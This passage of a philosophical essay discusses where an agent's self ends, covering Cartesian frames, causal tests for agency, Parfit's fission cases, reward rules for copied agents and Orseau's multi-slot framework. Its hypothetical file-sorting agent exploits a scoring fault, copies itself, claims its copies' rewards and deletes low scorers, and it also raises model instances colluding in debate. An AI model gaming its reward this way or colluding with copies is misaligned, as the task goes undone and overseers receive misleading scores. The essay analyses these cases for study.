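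(Strictly, these three worlds are too coarse to show that he observes the helper's readiness to obey, since "unasked" is the same world whatever the helper would have done. If it is split in two, the helper's readiness becomes observable. What an agent can observe thus depends on how finely the worlds are described as well as on where its boundary lies.)

The same partition gives a frame for the helper. He chooses the group, and his environment is now the set of functions q, so he faces a director whose request may depend on what he would do. He can no longer observe the request, as he could in his original frame, because in some columns his own choice affects whether it comes.

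Internalizing moves part of the environment into the agent. Take a partition F of E, and let E/F be the set of functions q that pick one environment from each group. The new frame is

(F × A, E/F, ⋆), where (f, a) ⋆ q = a · q(f)

If "would obey" and "would refuse" each get their own group in the director's frame, E/F contains only one function. The new environment therefore has a single state, and the new agent chooses both whether to ask and what the helper does. This is the frame of the pair. If the director then externalizes the helper's choice again, he gets the table with four rows, which includes options he didn't have at the start.

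| Starting agent | Operation | Can ensure "kept" | Can ensure "deleted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Commit to not asking | Yes | No |
| Director | Commit to asking | No | No |
| Director | Assume the helper would obey | Yes | Yes |
| Director | Assume the helper would refuse | Yes | No |
| Director | Internalize the helper's choice | Yes | Yes |
| Pair | Externalize the helper's choice | Yes | No |

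Internalizing and externalizing resemble widening and narrowing the self, but we can't tell from the table alone whether anything in the office has changed. Suppose the director installs software that makes the helper's computer carry out whatever he types. He has gained a power without redrawing the boundary, and an accurate frame with him as the agent must now include a row in which the file is certain to go. If he instead starts saying "we" where he used to say "I", he has redrawn the boundary by swapping one frame for another, and the helper can still refuse him.

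### Parts of an agent

The paper also defines two kinds of subagent, a term it uses for more than helpers that an agent builds or directs. An additive subagent faces the same environment with fewer options. For example, the director who has committed to asking is an additive subagent of the director who hasn't decided yet. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest using this relation to model one agent before and after a commitment. This suits goals about "now", because a commitment can change what the agent is able to ensure. Before he asks, the director can truthfully say "I can make sure the file is kept", but once he has asked, whether it is kept depends on the helper.

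A multiplicative subagent is a member of a team. Suppose the outcome f(x, y, z) depends on three choices, where x comes from a set X, y from Y and z from Z. An agent that chooses only x, with y and z as its environment, is a multiplicative subagent of one that chooses both x and y, with z as its environment. In the deletion example, X is the set of the director's options, Y is the set of the helper's, and Z has only one member. Both men are multiplicative subagents of the pair. Neither can ensure the deletion alone, but the pair can, so a team's power isn't simply the sum of its members' powers.

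(These definitions treat two frames as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns. For example, the pair has two ways of reaching "unasked", with a helper who would have obeyed and with one who wouldn't, and one of those rows can go.)

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that C is a subagent of D exactly when some intermediate frame is an additive subagent of D and has C as a multiplicative subagent. The larger agent first gives up some of its options, and the smaller agent is then a member of the resulting team. For example, the pair can commit to the director asking. Only the helper then has a choice left, and he can ensure either "deleted" or "refused".

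### Control excludes observation

None of the three agents both controls and observes the request. Garrabrant proves more generally that if the environment has at least one possible state, no set of worlds is both controllable and observable.

Suppose S is both controllable and observable, and let e be any column. Since the agent can prevent S, some option a₀ leads to a world outside S in that column. Since it can also ensure S, some option a₁ leads to a world inside S. And since it observes S, it has an option a that leads to the same world as a₀ if a's world is in S, and to the same world as a₁ if it isn't. If a's world is in S, it must be the same as a₀'s, which is outside S. If a's world is outside S, it must be the same as a₁'s, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictory.

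For example, an agent that controls whether it carries an umbrella can't also follow the policy "if I end up carrying an umbrella, leave it at home; otherwise, carry it".

The theorem needs both of its conditions. If the table had rows but no columns, every set would count as both controllable and observable, because there would be no cell to violate either definition. "Controllable" means that the agent can both ensure S and prevent it. If the agent can ensure S but not prevent it, a weaker result applies. The agent can then observe S only if S contains every world in the table, which means S happens whatever the agent does.

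An agent with only one option observes everything in this technical sense, since any policy that mixes its options is that same option. The director who has committed to asking therefore observes whether there is a request, though he controlled this a moment earlier. The theorem still holds, because it applies to one frame at a time.

An agent that widens its boundary therefore can't treat the things it now decides as given. The helper on his own can take the request as given and decide how to respond, but the pair can't, because it also decides the request. If the director regards the helper as part of himself, he becomes able to ensure the deletion, but he can no longer plan around the helper's answer as a fact about the outside world.

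### Looking for agents by experiment

The mathematics gives no reason to prefer one frame over another. Swapping rows and columns turns any environment into an agent, so even the weather can be treated as one. If one boundary is correct, the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from how things respond to change.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents in *Discovering Agents* as systems that would adapt their way of choosing if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water very well, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. They note that Flint's earlier proposal to look for parts of the universe that move predictably towards a few outcomes doesn't specify which part is the agent and which is its environment.

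The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with a probability of only 0.75. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9, so the mouse finds it with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. The experimenters then change the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials. A mouse that wants cheese starts choosing left.

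The model has one variable for each thing that happens (the mouse's choice, its position, whether it gets the cheese) and another for the rule governing each one. The experimenters change one rule at a time and see which others respond. To find out what the mouse wants for its own sake, they also cut links between the things that happen. If position no longer affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means. If its choice no longer affects anything, it stops responding to where the cheese is. An algorithm uses these results to label the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as the mouse's goal.

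Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the algorithm correctly identifies the decisions, the goals and the division into agents. Among other things, the agents must choose optimally whatever changes the experimenters make, must be aware of those changes, and must not switch between equally good rules for no reason. The experimenters must also be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like, which few real offices would allow.

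The method can show whether the director's helper is an agent. Suppose the delete command now moves files to an archive, and everybody knows it. A script that runs whatever the director types will behave as before, but a person who used to refuse because he didn't want to lose the file may start to obey. On this evidence, the person is an agent and the script isn't. In the causal model, the script is still part of the environment through which the director acts, not part of the director.

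The method groups decisions by tracing what they respond to, and counts each linked group of decisions and goals as one agent. If the director and the helper both responded directly to the same variable, such as free disk space, the algorithm would treat them as one agent. It would keep them apart if one cared only about his bonus and the other only about his wages. Kenton and colleagues assume that separate agents don't share a linked group, so their proof doesn't cover two distinct people who want the same thing. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the test to decide whether a cooperative helper is part of the director.

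The answer also depends on how much of a system's history one includes. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent, though the thermostat alone does not. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy no longer changes when its actions start to have different effects.

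### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can measure agency without first choosing a frame of reference. Their "frame" is broader than Garrabrant's, because it includes not only a boundary but also standards for what counts as the source of an action, as having a goal and as adapting. They argue that each of these four choices is arbitrary and can change whether something counts as an agent.

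They cite Niels Bohr's example of the boundary, in which a stick may or may not be part of the person holding it, depending on what he is doing with it. They also cite work by Nan Jiang on learning programs built from neural networks, where drawing the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers, can change which policy is optimal. Their account of an action's source relies on Kenton and colleagues, who themselves say that finding an agent in a causal model depends on the choice of variables.

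Goals are even harder to define. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as though that were its goal, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything. We need another principle to call some of these goals real and others silly, such as Daniel Dennett's suggestion that we should attribute goals where doing so helps explain what a system does. Adaptation has the same problem. A fixed rule that links each input to an output adapts in the sense that it gives new outputs for new inputs, but not in the sense of ever responding differently to the same input.

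Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't formally define a reference frame, offer a proof, or give a rule for choosing a frame. They also concede that the boundary may be a different kind of property from the other three, because drawing it means choosing which system to talk about. So in the file example, "the director can't ensure the deletion" and "the pair can" don't conflict, because they are about different agents, and they seem to conflict only if both speakers say "I".

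The two papers, which share Jonathan Richens as an author, disagree less than their titles suggest. In both, one has to choose the variables first. After that, whether the mouse changes its behaviour when someone moves the cheese is a question of fact. If Abel and colleagues' argument works, it shows that the answer depends on certain conditions. It doesn't follow that every choice of conditions is equally good, and "arbitrary" seems too strong for a choice that can make predictions better or worse. For example, a causal model without a variable for the helper would be bad at predicting when files disappear.

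Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise a measure by MacDermott and others, which rates how directed a decision is at a goal by how well one can predict the decision by assuming that the agent optimises for that goal. In one counterexample, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that has none. Every path is then equally good, so searching looks the same as wandering. The measure gives zero in such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest score any behaviour could get.

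This shows that watching the mouse in one empty grid isn't enough. That is less of a problem for Kenton's approach, where the experimenter can put cheese in the grid and see what happens. Rajcic and Søgaard also give an example with two mice, each of which has to predict the other. The calculations become intractable as the number of possible decisions grows, but a quantity that nobody can compute may still have a value. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it's absent, and may be a sign that the model is inadequate.

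Their strongest point is about how finely to describe a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry? Similarly, a director who never deletes the file himself may have the goal "I do not delete the file" with either a narrow or a wide boundary around "I". While he works alone, he behaves the same way in both cases. If he has a helper and runs short of disk space, he asks the helper to delete the file under the narrow boundary but not under the wide one. An experiment could distinguish these two hypotheses, but it couldn't rule out every finer version, such as a boundary that includes the helper only on weekdays, so the person describing him would always have some choice.

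### What a frame leaves open

Anyone who uses Cartesian frames to describe an agent's boundary has to choose that boundary by deciding which rows and columns to include. What counts as control or observation then depends on that choice. The definitions don't show whether the helper really could refuse, or whether an agent that is certain to take the ten-dollar bill really has the option of taking the five. The framework avoids that puzzle by assuming that the agent can choose freely among its rows.

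The basic theory also contains no probabilities and doesn't predict what an agent will do. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities to future work and expect utilities to be easier to add. With both, one could say how likely the director is to get the file deleted if he asks, which is often more useful than knowing whether he can ensure it.

An indexical goal also needs a centre, because it is somebody's goal, but a frame has only a set of options called "the agent". In the frame of the pair, that set belongs to the director and the helper together, and the table doesn't specify which of them is "I" when one of them says it. One could add a boundary rule that an agent's own acts are the choices that make up its row. The director's row would then include his request but not the helper's keystrokes, while the pair's row would include both. But this rule can't be applied until somebody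 has picked the frame, and it covers only acts. The deletion is an outcome that required both men, and deciding who is responsible for it requires another rule.

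## Counting copies as oneself

Everybody in the office can tell the director from his helper, even if they disagree about where the director's boundary lies. With copying, they can no longer tell which person is the director. If a machine turned him into two men with all his memories, both would say "I" and remember hiring the helper. Philosophers call this fission and usually use a person as the example.

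### One person and two continuers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that his body is dying, while his two brothers have healthy bodies but ruined brains. A surgeon divides Parfit's brain and puts one half into each brother. Each of the two men who wake up has Parfit's character, seems to remember his life and believes that he is Parfit.

Parfit considers the possible answers to what has happened to him. People have survived losing half of their brain, so if the surgeon had saved only one half, we would say that Parfit survived in the body that received it. With both halves saved, he can't have become just one of the men, because there is no reason to pick one over the other. He can't be both, at least in the usual sense. If he were both, they would be one man, yet they can live in different towns and argue with each other. The remaining answer is that he is neither man,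 so he no longer exists.

Parfit argues that this shouldn't trouble him. His relation to each man contains everything it would have contained if the other operation had failed, and in that case he would have survived. A second success can hardly turn survival into something as bad as death. He therefore thinks that relation R, not identity, is what matters when people want to survive. Relation R is a continuity of memory, intention and character, with the right kind of cause. A person can stand in relation R to several later people but can be identical with only one.

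If Parfit is right, someone whose goal is "I survive" does not meet it if he divides in two, but he loses nothing that made the goal worth having. He might replace it with "somebody related to me by R survives". Judged by his old rule, this is a switch, because neither of the two resulting people counted toward the goal under that rule and both count under the new one. He could reply that relation R was all he ever wanted, and that he called it "I" because he had never had one without the other. That reply is easier to believe if he gave it before he had anything to gain from a copy.

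David Lewis, in *Survival and Identity* (1976), tries to avoid choosing between identity and relation R. He treats a person as a series of stages, spread out in time as a road is spread out in space. Two people share every stage before the operation and separate after it, just as two roads can share a bridge. On this view there were two people all along, and both survive. We count one man in the waiting room because we count by what is there at the time, as someone standing on the bridge might count one road.

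Parfit objected with a case in which one of the two men dies soon after the operation. That man wanted to survive and didn't, even though relation R connects him before the operation to the man who lives on. Lewis answered in a postscript that the two men shared one brain before the operation, so neither could have a wish about himself alone. They could only share the wish "let us survive", which can be read weakly, as requiring at least one of them to live on, or strongly, as requiring both to. Someone who never expected to divide has had no reason to choose between these readings.

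A single thought in the waiting room thus has two centres, one for each man. On Lewis's account, counting both continuers doesn't redraw the boundary of the self, because both were there from the start. Awkwardly, this makes the number of people in the waiting room depend on what the surgeon does next. For a program that anybody can copy at any time, "I" would refer to an unknown number of continuers. Other philosophers let the patient's own attitudes determine who survives.

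### Ways for two AI systems to be "the same"

"Same" has more possible meanings for software than for patients. A language model is a large network of learned numbers, its weights, and one set of weights can run thousands of conversations at once. Two of its outputs can come from "the same AI" in several ways:

| What the two outputs share | When they share it |
|---|---|
| First training | Both models started from the same long first round of training, even if developers then trained them differently |
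| Weights | Exactly the same learned numbers produced both |
| Context | The model had the same text in front of it both times |
| Activations | Both depend on the same intermediate calculations inside the network |
| Memory | Both processes could use the same store of notes |
| Reward | Training adjusts both according to the same reward |
| Role in training | Both come from the same kind of situation, such as writing code, and training treats that kind of situation in one way |

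Players can share weights without sharing a reward. Suppose one model plays red, blue and green in a board game, and training adjusts each colour's moves according to that colour's reward. The three players have the same weights and may share activations, but training doesn't directly encourage red to help green. Conversely, two companies could let their models take turns writing an answer and train both on one joint reward, even though the models have no weights in common.

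The relevant sense of "I" or "my" depends on the goal. For "my reward is high", a shared reward seems the natural criterion. For "I survive", the weights or the memory might matter more, since an operator can end a conversation and keep both. An observer who wants to know whether two instances of one model might collude in a debate will care about their shared weights, even if their rewards are opposed. Experiments are needed to find out how far trained models themselves extend "my".

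### "Maximise my reward" with four reward counters

Suppose a scoring program gives an agent 4 points in the morning for sorting the day's files. If the agent sorts them, it ends the day with 4 points. It can also use points to make copies of itself, at 1 point each. If it makes three, it has 1 point left and no time to sort anything. Each copy has its own counter, and a fault in the scoring program starts these counters at 10, 10 and 0. The agent can then delete any of the four, including itself.

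The instruction "maximise my reward" doesn't determine what it should do. Here are four ways to complete it:

| Whose reward counts | Do the job | Make three copies | Then delete the original and the copy with 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original's only | 4 | 1 | Nothing |
| Sum over everyone running | 4 | 21 | 20 |
| Average over everyone running | 4 | 5.25 | 10 |
| Best of everyone running | 4 | 10 | 10 |
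| *Are the files sorted?* | *Yes* | *No* | *No* |

If only the original counts, copying lowers the score by 3 points. It raises the score under the other three rules, each under a different condition. The sum rises whenever the copies together earn more than the 3 points used to make them. Three copies with 2 points each would be enough, since the total would be 7, although the original and each copy would have less than the 4 points the agent could have earned alone. The average rises only if the copies' earnings, minus those 3 points, come to more than 4 points per copy. Here they come to (20 − 3)/3, or about 5.7. Under the best-copy rule, the score rises if at least one copy has more than 4 points.

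In this example, deleting poor performers raises only the average. Deleting the copy with 0 raises it from 5.25 to 7, and deleting the original as well raises it to 10. An agent that maximizes the average therefore has a reason to delete itself if its copies have done better. Deleting the copy with 0 leaves the sum at 21, and deleting the original as well lowers it to 20, though deleting a copy with a negative score would raise the sum. The best score doesn't change when the poor performers are deleted, so an agent that maximizes it has no reason to delete or keep them.

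The figure of 10 also depends on leaving deleted copies out of the average. If they stay in it with a score of 0, the average after the deletions is 20/4 = 5, slightly lower than before, and the agent does better to leave every copy running. So an averaging rule has to specify how to treat copies that no longer exist.

In the formula v(w, B(w, c)), moving from "the original's only" to any of the other rules changes B, because it adds counters to the list. Replacing the sum with the average changes v, the way the agent turns the list into a number, but keeps the list the same. Checking only who belongs to the self would miss the change to v, which also raises a score without improving anything.

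Suppose the agent's rule has always counted only the original, and after making the copies the agent claims the total of 21. Under the old rule its score fell from 4 to 1, and switching rules added 20. The agent has redrawn its boundary by widening the self to include the copies. If the designers had told it to maximise the total over all running copies, claiming that total would not be redrawing. If nobody thought about copies when they wrote "my reward", the old rule may give no answer, and the agent is filling a gap in the rule, perhaps in its own favour.

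The unsorted files are partly a separate problem, because the copies have points only through a fault in the scoring program. If each copy had to sort files to earn its points, the sum would track the work done, and the agent could count the copies as itself fairly harmlessly. The agent strays furthest from its job when the scoring is faulty and it can also choose whom to count as itself.

### When every copy is supposed to count

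Engineers sometimes want an agent to copy itself. In *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues (2023) start from wireless networks in which devices move and many messages never arrive, so sending several copies of a message improves the odds that one gets through. They treat each message as an agent that decides how many copies of itself to make and which routes those copies take.

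Their score has two parts. The agent pays the costs of all its copies added together, but it earns the reward for success only from the copy that does best, because a second copy of a delivered message is worth nothing:

total = (sum of every copy's costs) + (best copy's success)

This settles in advance the question that the file-sorting example left open. When the agent counts its copies, it is following its goal as stated. If success means sorted files, the copying agent in the earlier example scores −3, the deduction for making three copies, however many points their counters show.

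Counting only its best copy still leads an agent to take risks that it would refuse on its own. Wolfe and colleagues compare a safer gamble that pays 10 on average, with a spread (standard deviation) of 1, and a riskier one that pays 5 on average, with a spread of 30. A single agent should take the safer gamble. With two copies, the expected best result is about 11 if both take the safer gamble, 20 if they take one each, and 22 if both take the riskier one. For two independent draws from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, the expected higher draw is μ + σ/√π, so a large spread can make up for a low mean.

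It can also be best for copies to choose different options. If one option always yields 100 and the other averages 70 with a long tail of high results, the expected best result is 100 when two copies both choose the safe option, 104 when both choose the risky one, and 116 when one copy chooses each. Similarly, if agents have to cross a grid by one of three bridges, and one bridge, chosen at random, is broken, copies that take different bridges can't all fail because of the broken one.

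Designers also have to choose how to reward the copies after they separate. In the standard design that Wolfe and colleagues use for comparison, only the best copy gets the reward for success, so a copy that crosses safely may get nothing because another did better. The copies therefore compete, and to predict its own reward, each has to remember what the others set out to do. In the multicopy design, each copy learns to reach the goal as well as it can, as though it were alone. The agent takes the maximum over copies only when it decides how many to make and where to send them. The designers have thus given "my reward" one meaning for the agent that is about to divide and another for each copy on its way.

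### Orseau's slots

AIXI, the ideal learner that receives a single stream of observations and rewards, has no natural way to represent being copied. Laurent Orseau proposed an extension in two papers in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider, 2014). *The Multi-slot Framework* sets out the mathematics, and *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (Orseau, 2014) applies it to two thought experiments about moving and copying an agent.

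A slot is a place where an agent's program and memory can run, such as a computer. At each time step, every agent chooses an action. The environment copies agents into other slots or deletes them, then sends each remaining agent an observation that includes a reward. The agents can't affect one another. They don't know which slot they occupy unless the environment reveals it, so two copies with the same history have to guess which slot they are in.

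Normally an agent's future observations are the next ones to arrive. When an agent can be copied, Orseau finds no single obvious definition and lists a range of candidates. The agent might count the observations that arrive at slot 1, at its present slot, at the first of its copies, or at all of them. It might also count those of every agent with the same history, even one with which it shares no common ancestor. Orseau also includes an arbitrary choice, the slot whose number is the t-th prime, which the mathematics allows as readily as the others.

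He works out three definitions in detail:

- A copy-centred agent counts the observations of all its copies. Orseau calls it a "contentist", because it goes by the information in its memory.
- A static slot-centred agent counts what happens in one fixed slot, which Orseau compares to a bank account.
- A dynamic slot-centred agent counts what happens in whichever slot it believes it occupies now. Orseau calls both kinds of slot-centred agent "locationists".

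The copy-centred agent divides its weight equally among the copies made at each step, so it averages their values. Orseau avoids adding the values up because the number of copies could grow faster than the discount factor γ shrinks the value of later rewards. For example, one of his environments copies each agent at every step and shows one of the pair a 0 and the other a 1, whatever they do. Suppose these numbers are also rewards. After t steps there are 2ᵗ agents, and half of them have just received a 1. The discounted sum is 1 + 2γ + (2γ)² + …, which is infinite if γ is a half or more. The average is half the highest possible score. Under the best-copy rule, the agent gets a perfect score because some copy has seen only 1s.

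### Moving, and copying with a delay

The second paper's abstract describes the first thought experiment as a choice about being copied. But in the experiment itself, the environment empties the old slot at once, so the agent moves and there is only ever one of it. The agent gets a reward of R′ if it stays and R if it moves to the next slot.

In the second experiment, moving takes longer. If an agent chooses to go, a copy of it in the next slot gets R, while the agent in the old slot gets 0 and disappears one step later. An agent that stays gets R′, as before.

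| Agent | Immediate move | Copy first, delete one step later |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-centred | Goes if R is greater than R′ | Goes only if R is greater than R′ × (2 − γ)/(1 − γ) |
| Static slot-centred | Stays | Stays |
| Dynamic slot-centred | Stays | Stays |
| Ordinary AIXI, after enough experience | Goes if R is greater than R′ | Goes if R is greater than R′ |

The slot-centred agents stay however large R is, as long as R′ is above zero, because they give no value to a reward in another slot. The copy-centred agent is harder to predict. Let V be the value it gives to copying at every opportunity. Each time, it gives half its weight to a copy that gets R and carries on, and half to one that gets nothing and then vanishes. So V = ½(R + γV), which gives V = R/(2 − γ). Always staying is worth R′/(1 − γ).

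If γ is 0.9 and R′ is 1, staying is worth 10. An immediate move is worth more than staying if R is greater than 1, but a delayed move is worth more only if R is greater than 11. That threshold rises to 101 if γ is 0.99. With γ at 0.9 and R at 10, repeated immediate moves are worth 100 and repeated delayed moves about 9.

So a single time step of overlap turns an excellent offer into one the agent refuses. The agent sets the weights when the copies appear and doesn't redistribute them if a copy later vanishes, so deleted copies still count in the average. A copy-centred agent with counters at 1, 10, 10 and 0 would gain nothing by deleting the copies with low counters a step later. It could still gain by deleting them in the same step as the copying, because they would then never receive any weight. It is odd that so much depends on whether copying and deletion happen in the same time step,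 when whoever writes the model chooses how long a step is.

The ordinary AIXI follows the reward. It never expects to be the one that disappears, because whichever agent is there to make the next choice has only a history of surviving to learn from. Orseau calls this "a kind of 'anthropic effect'". AIXI has no way of representing that there are copies, so it isn't counting their rewards as its own.

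Suppose a static slot-centred agent has to learn how its world works, and R and R′ are equal. If something forces it to follow a fixed pattern for long enough, such as always moving, it then keeps to that pattern for good. Its goal refers to one particular slot, and it only gives weight to worlds in which it has been in that slot all along. In those worlds, its habits have evidently kept it there, and a change might take it away. An agent that cares only about its location can thus go on teleporting for ever while believing that it has never moved. The agent is wrong about w, but it hasn't redrawn its boundary, since B is the same as before.

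None of these agents redraws its own boundary, because each has its definition of the future built in. The experiments can show what each definition leads to, but not which one a builder should install. A builder who wrote "maximise your future reward" with only one machine in mind has not chosen among these definitions.

### Before and after the copying

Before it is copied, the egoist in *Where do selfish values come from?* wants its later self to give the other copy two units of pleasure, but that later self takes one unit for itself instead. The egoist's boundary rule B may stay the same while its centre moves, as the centre of a goal about "now" does. Before the copying, the centre is the agent who is about to divide, so the rule "my later selves count" includes both copies. Afterwards, the centre is one of the copies, and the same rule excludes the other because it is not a later self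 of that copy.

An agent could still redraw the boundary of itself here. Suppose the director promises beforehand to share the bonus with his copy. A copy who ends up with all the money might say that somebody else made the promise. If he also insists on the director's salary and pension, he is counting himself as the director only when it benefits him.

The conflict changes if both copies get the choice at the same time. Each can take one unit or give the other two:

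| My reward | The other takes | The other gives |
|---|---|---|
| **I take** | 1 | 3 |
| **I give** | 0 | 2 |

Each agent gets one more unit by taking than by giving, whatever the other does. But if the two are exact copies in identical rooms, they will choose alike, so they get 1 unit each if they take and 2 each if they give. A selfish copy that recognizes this will give, even though it cares nothing for the other. If it instead treats the other's choice as fixed, it will take, and so will the other.

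Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, builds this sort of reasoning into a theory of choice. He defines a "linking" as a restriction on which pairs of decisions two agents could reach, and calls it self-confirming if it comes true whenever both believe it. In the table above, "we will choose the same" is self-confirming, but "we will choose differently" is not, because two identical agents who believed it would still choose alike. His agents accept any self-confirming linking with others who would do the same. Agents who aren't identical must also agree on how to divide the gains, and Armstrong leaves the method open.

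None of this helps the egoist in the forum example, where only one copy gets to choose and the other can't make a decision that harms it. The egoist would have to commit itself beforehand. One of Armstrong's principles lets agents commit their future selves, for instance by leaving money in escrow or rewriting their own motives. But he excludes future copies that have forgotten the commitment or have different preferences. Selfish copies have different preferences, since each wants the gain for itself, so the principle doesn't cover them.

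### How a selfish agent bets

Armstrong compares selfish copies to two nationalists in different countries who both believe "my country right or wrong". A copy-altruistic agent, by contrast, wants the same things as its copies. It may refuse to share a chocolate bar with a stranger, but it doesn't mind whether it or its copy eats the bar.

Armstrong uses the Sleeping Beauty problem to show what difference this makes. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day and wake her again on Tuesday. In another version, a machine creates one Beauty after heads and two, in identical rooms, after tails. Philosophers disagree about whether a waking Beauty should think the chance of heads is a half or a third. Armstrong instead supposes that at every awakening somebody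 offers her a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails, and asks how much she should pay for it.

Let x be the price in pounds. A copy-altruistic Beauty who adds up her copies' gains counts the tails profit twice. Her expected gain is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x, or 1 − 1.5x, so she buys at any price below two thirds of a pound. A Beauty who averages over her copies counts the profit once. Her expected gain is ½(1 − x) − ½x, or ½ − x, so she pays at most half a pound. The file-sorting agent faced the same choice between sum and average.

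For a selfish Beauty the answer depends on what "selfish" means. Armstrong names the two possible women Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. After tails both exist. After heads only one does, with an equal chance of either. He calculates what each outcome is worth to Sleeping Beauty:

| Outcome | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | ¼ | −x | −x |
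| Heads, only Snow White exists | ¼ | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | ½ | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| **Highest price worth paying** | | **⅔** | **½** |

A physically selfish agent cares about one particular body, so it doesn't care what happens in a world where a different body woke up instead. A psychologically selfish agent cares about whoever has its mind, so it cares about Snow White if only she exists. When both women exist, as they do after tails, neither kind of agent cares about the other woman. The two definitions lead to different prices because they differ on the world where only one woman exists.

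Armstrong points out that even a selfish agent has to care about some later version of itself, or it could hardly make decisions at all. There are several ways to define which versions count as itself. He concludes in a footnote that selfishness "is not a stable concept" and that agents able to change their definition of it will want to.

That seems to contradict the argument that a rational agent gains nothing by redrawing its boundary. The egoist who is about to divide has a motive to become copy-altruistic, but an agent that is only comparing physical with psychological selfishness does not. It will judge both definitions by the one it already holds, and Armstrong gives no argument that it would prefer the other. His remark therefore seems to hold only for agents that expect to divide.

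Armstrong would also start from what an agent wants and derive a useful notion of identity from that. He thinks philosophers have this backwards, because they usually decide who a person is first and then derive what a selfish person should want. On his approach, an agent that really cares equally about all its copies makes no mistake in counting them as itself. But this doesn't protect against an agent whose wants change to suit the occasion.

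### Whether selfish goals survive reflection

*Where do selfish values come from?* describes three ways to build a selfish agent. One agent values its own perceptions, as AIXI does. Another has a fixed goal about the world that includes a detailed description of the agent. The third starts out caring about everybody and, each time it observes something, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

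Agents of the first and third kinds would choose to change themselves if they could. Wei Dai's post tests them with a puzzle called the counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for some money, and on heads it pays out a much larger sum, but only to an agent that would have paid on tails. Before the toss, it is better to be the sort of agent that pays. After seeing tails, an agent that cares only about what it perceives gains nothing by paying, so it refuses. Commenters doubt that this settles much, because the right answer to the puzzle is disputed. Dai then offers the copying example as an objection that may be easier to accept.

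The second kind of agent is stable, but people don't seem to be agents of this kind, since they aren't born with a detailed description of themselves in their heads. One commenter replies that they don't need one. A number stored in a computer's memory can mark a position in a file on that computer's disk. It still marks the right place if the whole machine is moved, but marks something else if it is entered into a different machine. "Me" could work the same way, by pointing at whatever contains the pointer. If the whole machine is duplicated, each pointer marks a place on its own disk, so the two copies have the same pointer but different interests. A description, by contrast, fits both copies equally well at the moment of copying, so an agent that cares about whoever meets the description cares about both.

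Reflection might therefore change a selfish agent in one of two ways. The post suggests that an artificial agent of the third kind would freeze its present values and become one of the second kind. If it freezes them as a description, it will treat later copies as equals, and the egoist's conflict with its copy disappears. But if the description includes a serial number or a location, one copy gets everything. A person could instead decide that letting observations narrow their concern was a mistake, and return to their earlier values. Someone who returned to the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish.

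The author doesn't know which to recommend. Rewinding extends the agent's concern as widely as possible, so the agent takes on other people's losses as well as their good fortune. The file-sorting agent, by contrast, identifies with two copies that have 10 points and then deletes the one with 0, claiming the high scores without taking on the low one.

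## Whether identifying with others can make them oneself

The file-sorting agent identified with its richest copies because this raised its score. Most people would say that identifying with somebody doesn't make you that person. Several philosophers at least partly disagree, because they think a person's boundaries depend in part on that person's own concerns, beliefs or plans. If they are right, an agent could meet the goal "I survive" by changing its attitude, without changing the boundary rule.

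Suppose Mara will die tonight. Over the past year she has come to care about Tom, a stranger in another town, as much as about herself. She plans for his old age and dreads his dental appointments, though he has never heard of her. Does she survive as Tom?

### Becoming the people one cares about

Johnston, in *Surviving Death* (2010), comes closest to saying yes. He thinks that truly good people live on after death in the people who outlive them. Luper, in *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death*, sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

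1. There is no lasting self. Each morning a perspective opens, with a body and some furniture in it. We mistake the series of perspectives for one lasting thing, much as we mistake a series of still pictures for a gangster on a cinema screen.
2. What we are is persons, so something other than a self has to link a person today with a person tomorrow.
3. We usually assume that nature determines who we will be, and that we should then look after that person's interests. In fact, we are the people whose interests we identify with.
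4. An extremely good person gives other people's interests the same weight as her own, so she identifies with people who will be alive after she dies.
5. She therefore survives in them.

Identifying with an interest here means including it in one's plans as one normally includes the interests of one's future self. To support the third step, Johnston compares identity to colour. He holds that a person's responses to certain interests help make them hers, just as people's responses to a surface help make it red. He thinks this best explains how two communities could treat different future people as themselves without either community misreading the evidence.

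If the third step is right, Mara survives as Tom, provided she really identifies with his interests. That step doesn't require her to be extremely good, which she isn't, since she has picked out only one man. Luper notes that, on this view, even an evil person could in theory live on through others, such as clones. But a decision made tonight would probably not be enough, because a pattern of identification is a standing disposition to plan, fear and make sacrifices for someone.

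The comparison with colour may not help her much. A surface's colour depends on how ordinary viewers see it in ordinary light, not on whether one viewer resolves to see it as red. By that standard, who Tom is depends on how people in general respond to him, and they respond to him as Tom.

### Choosing what "I" refers to

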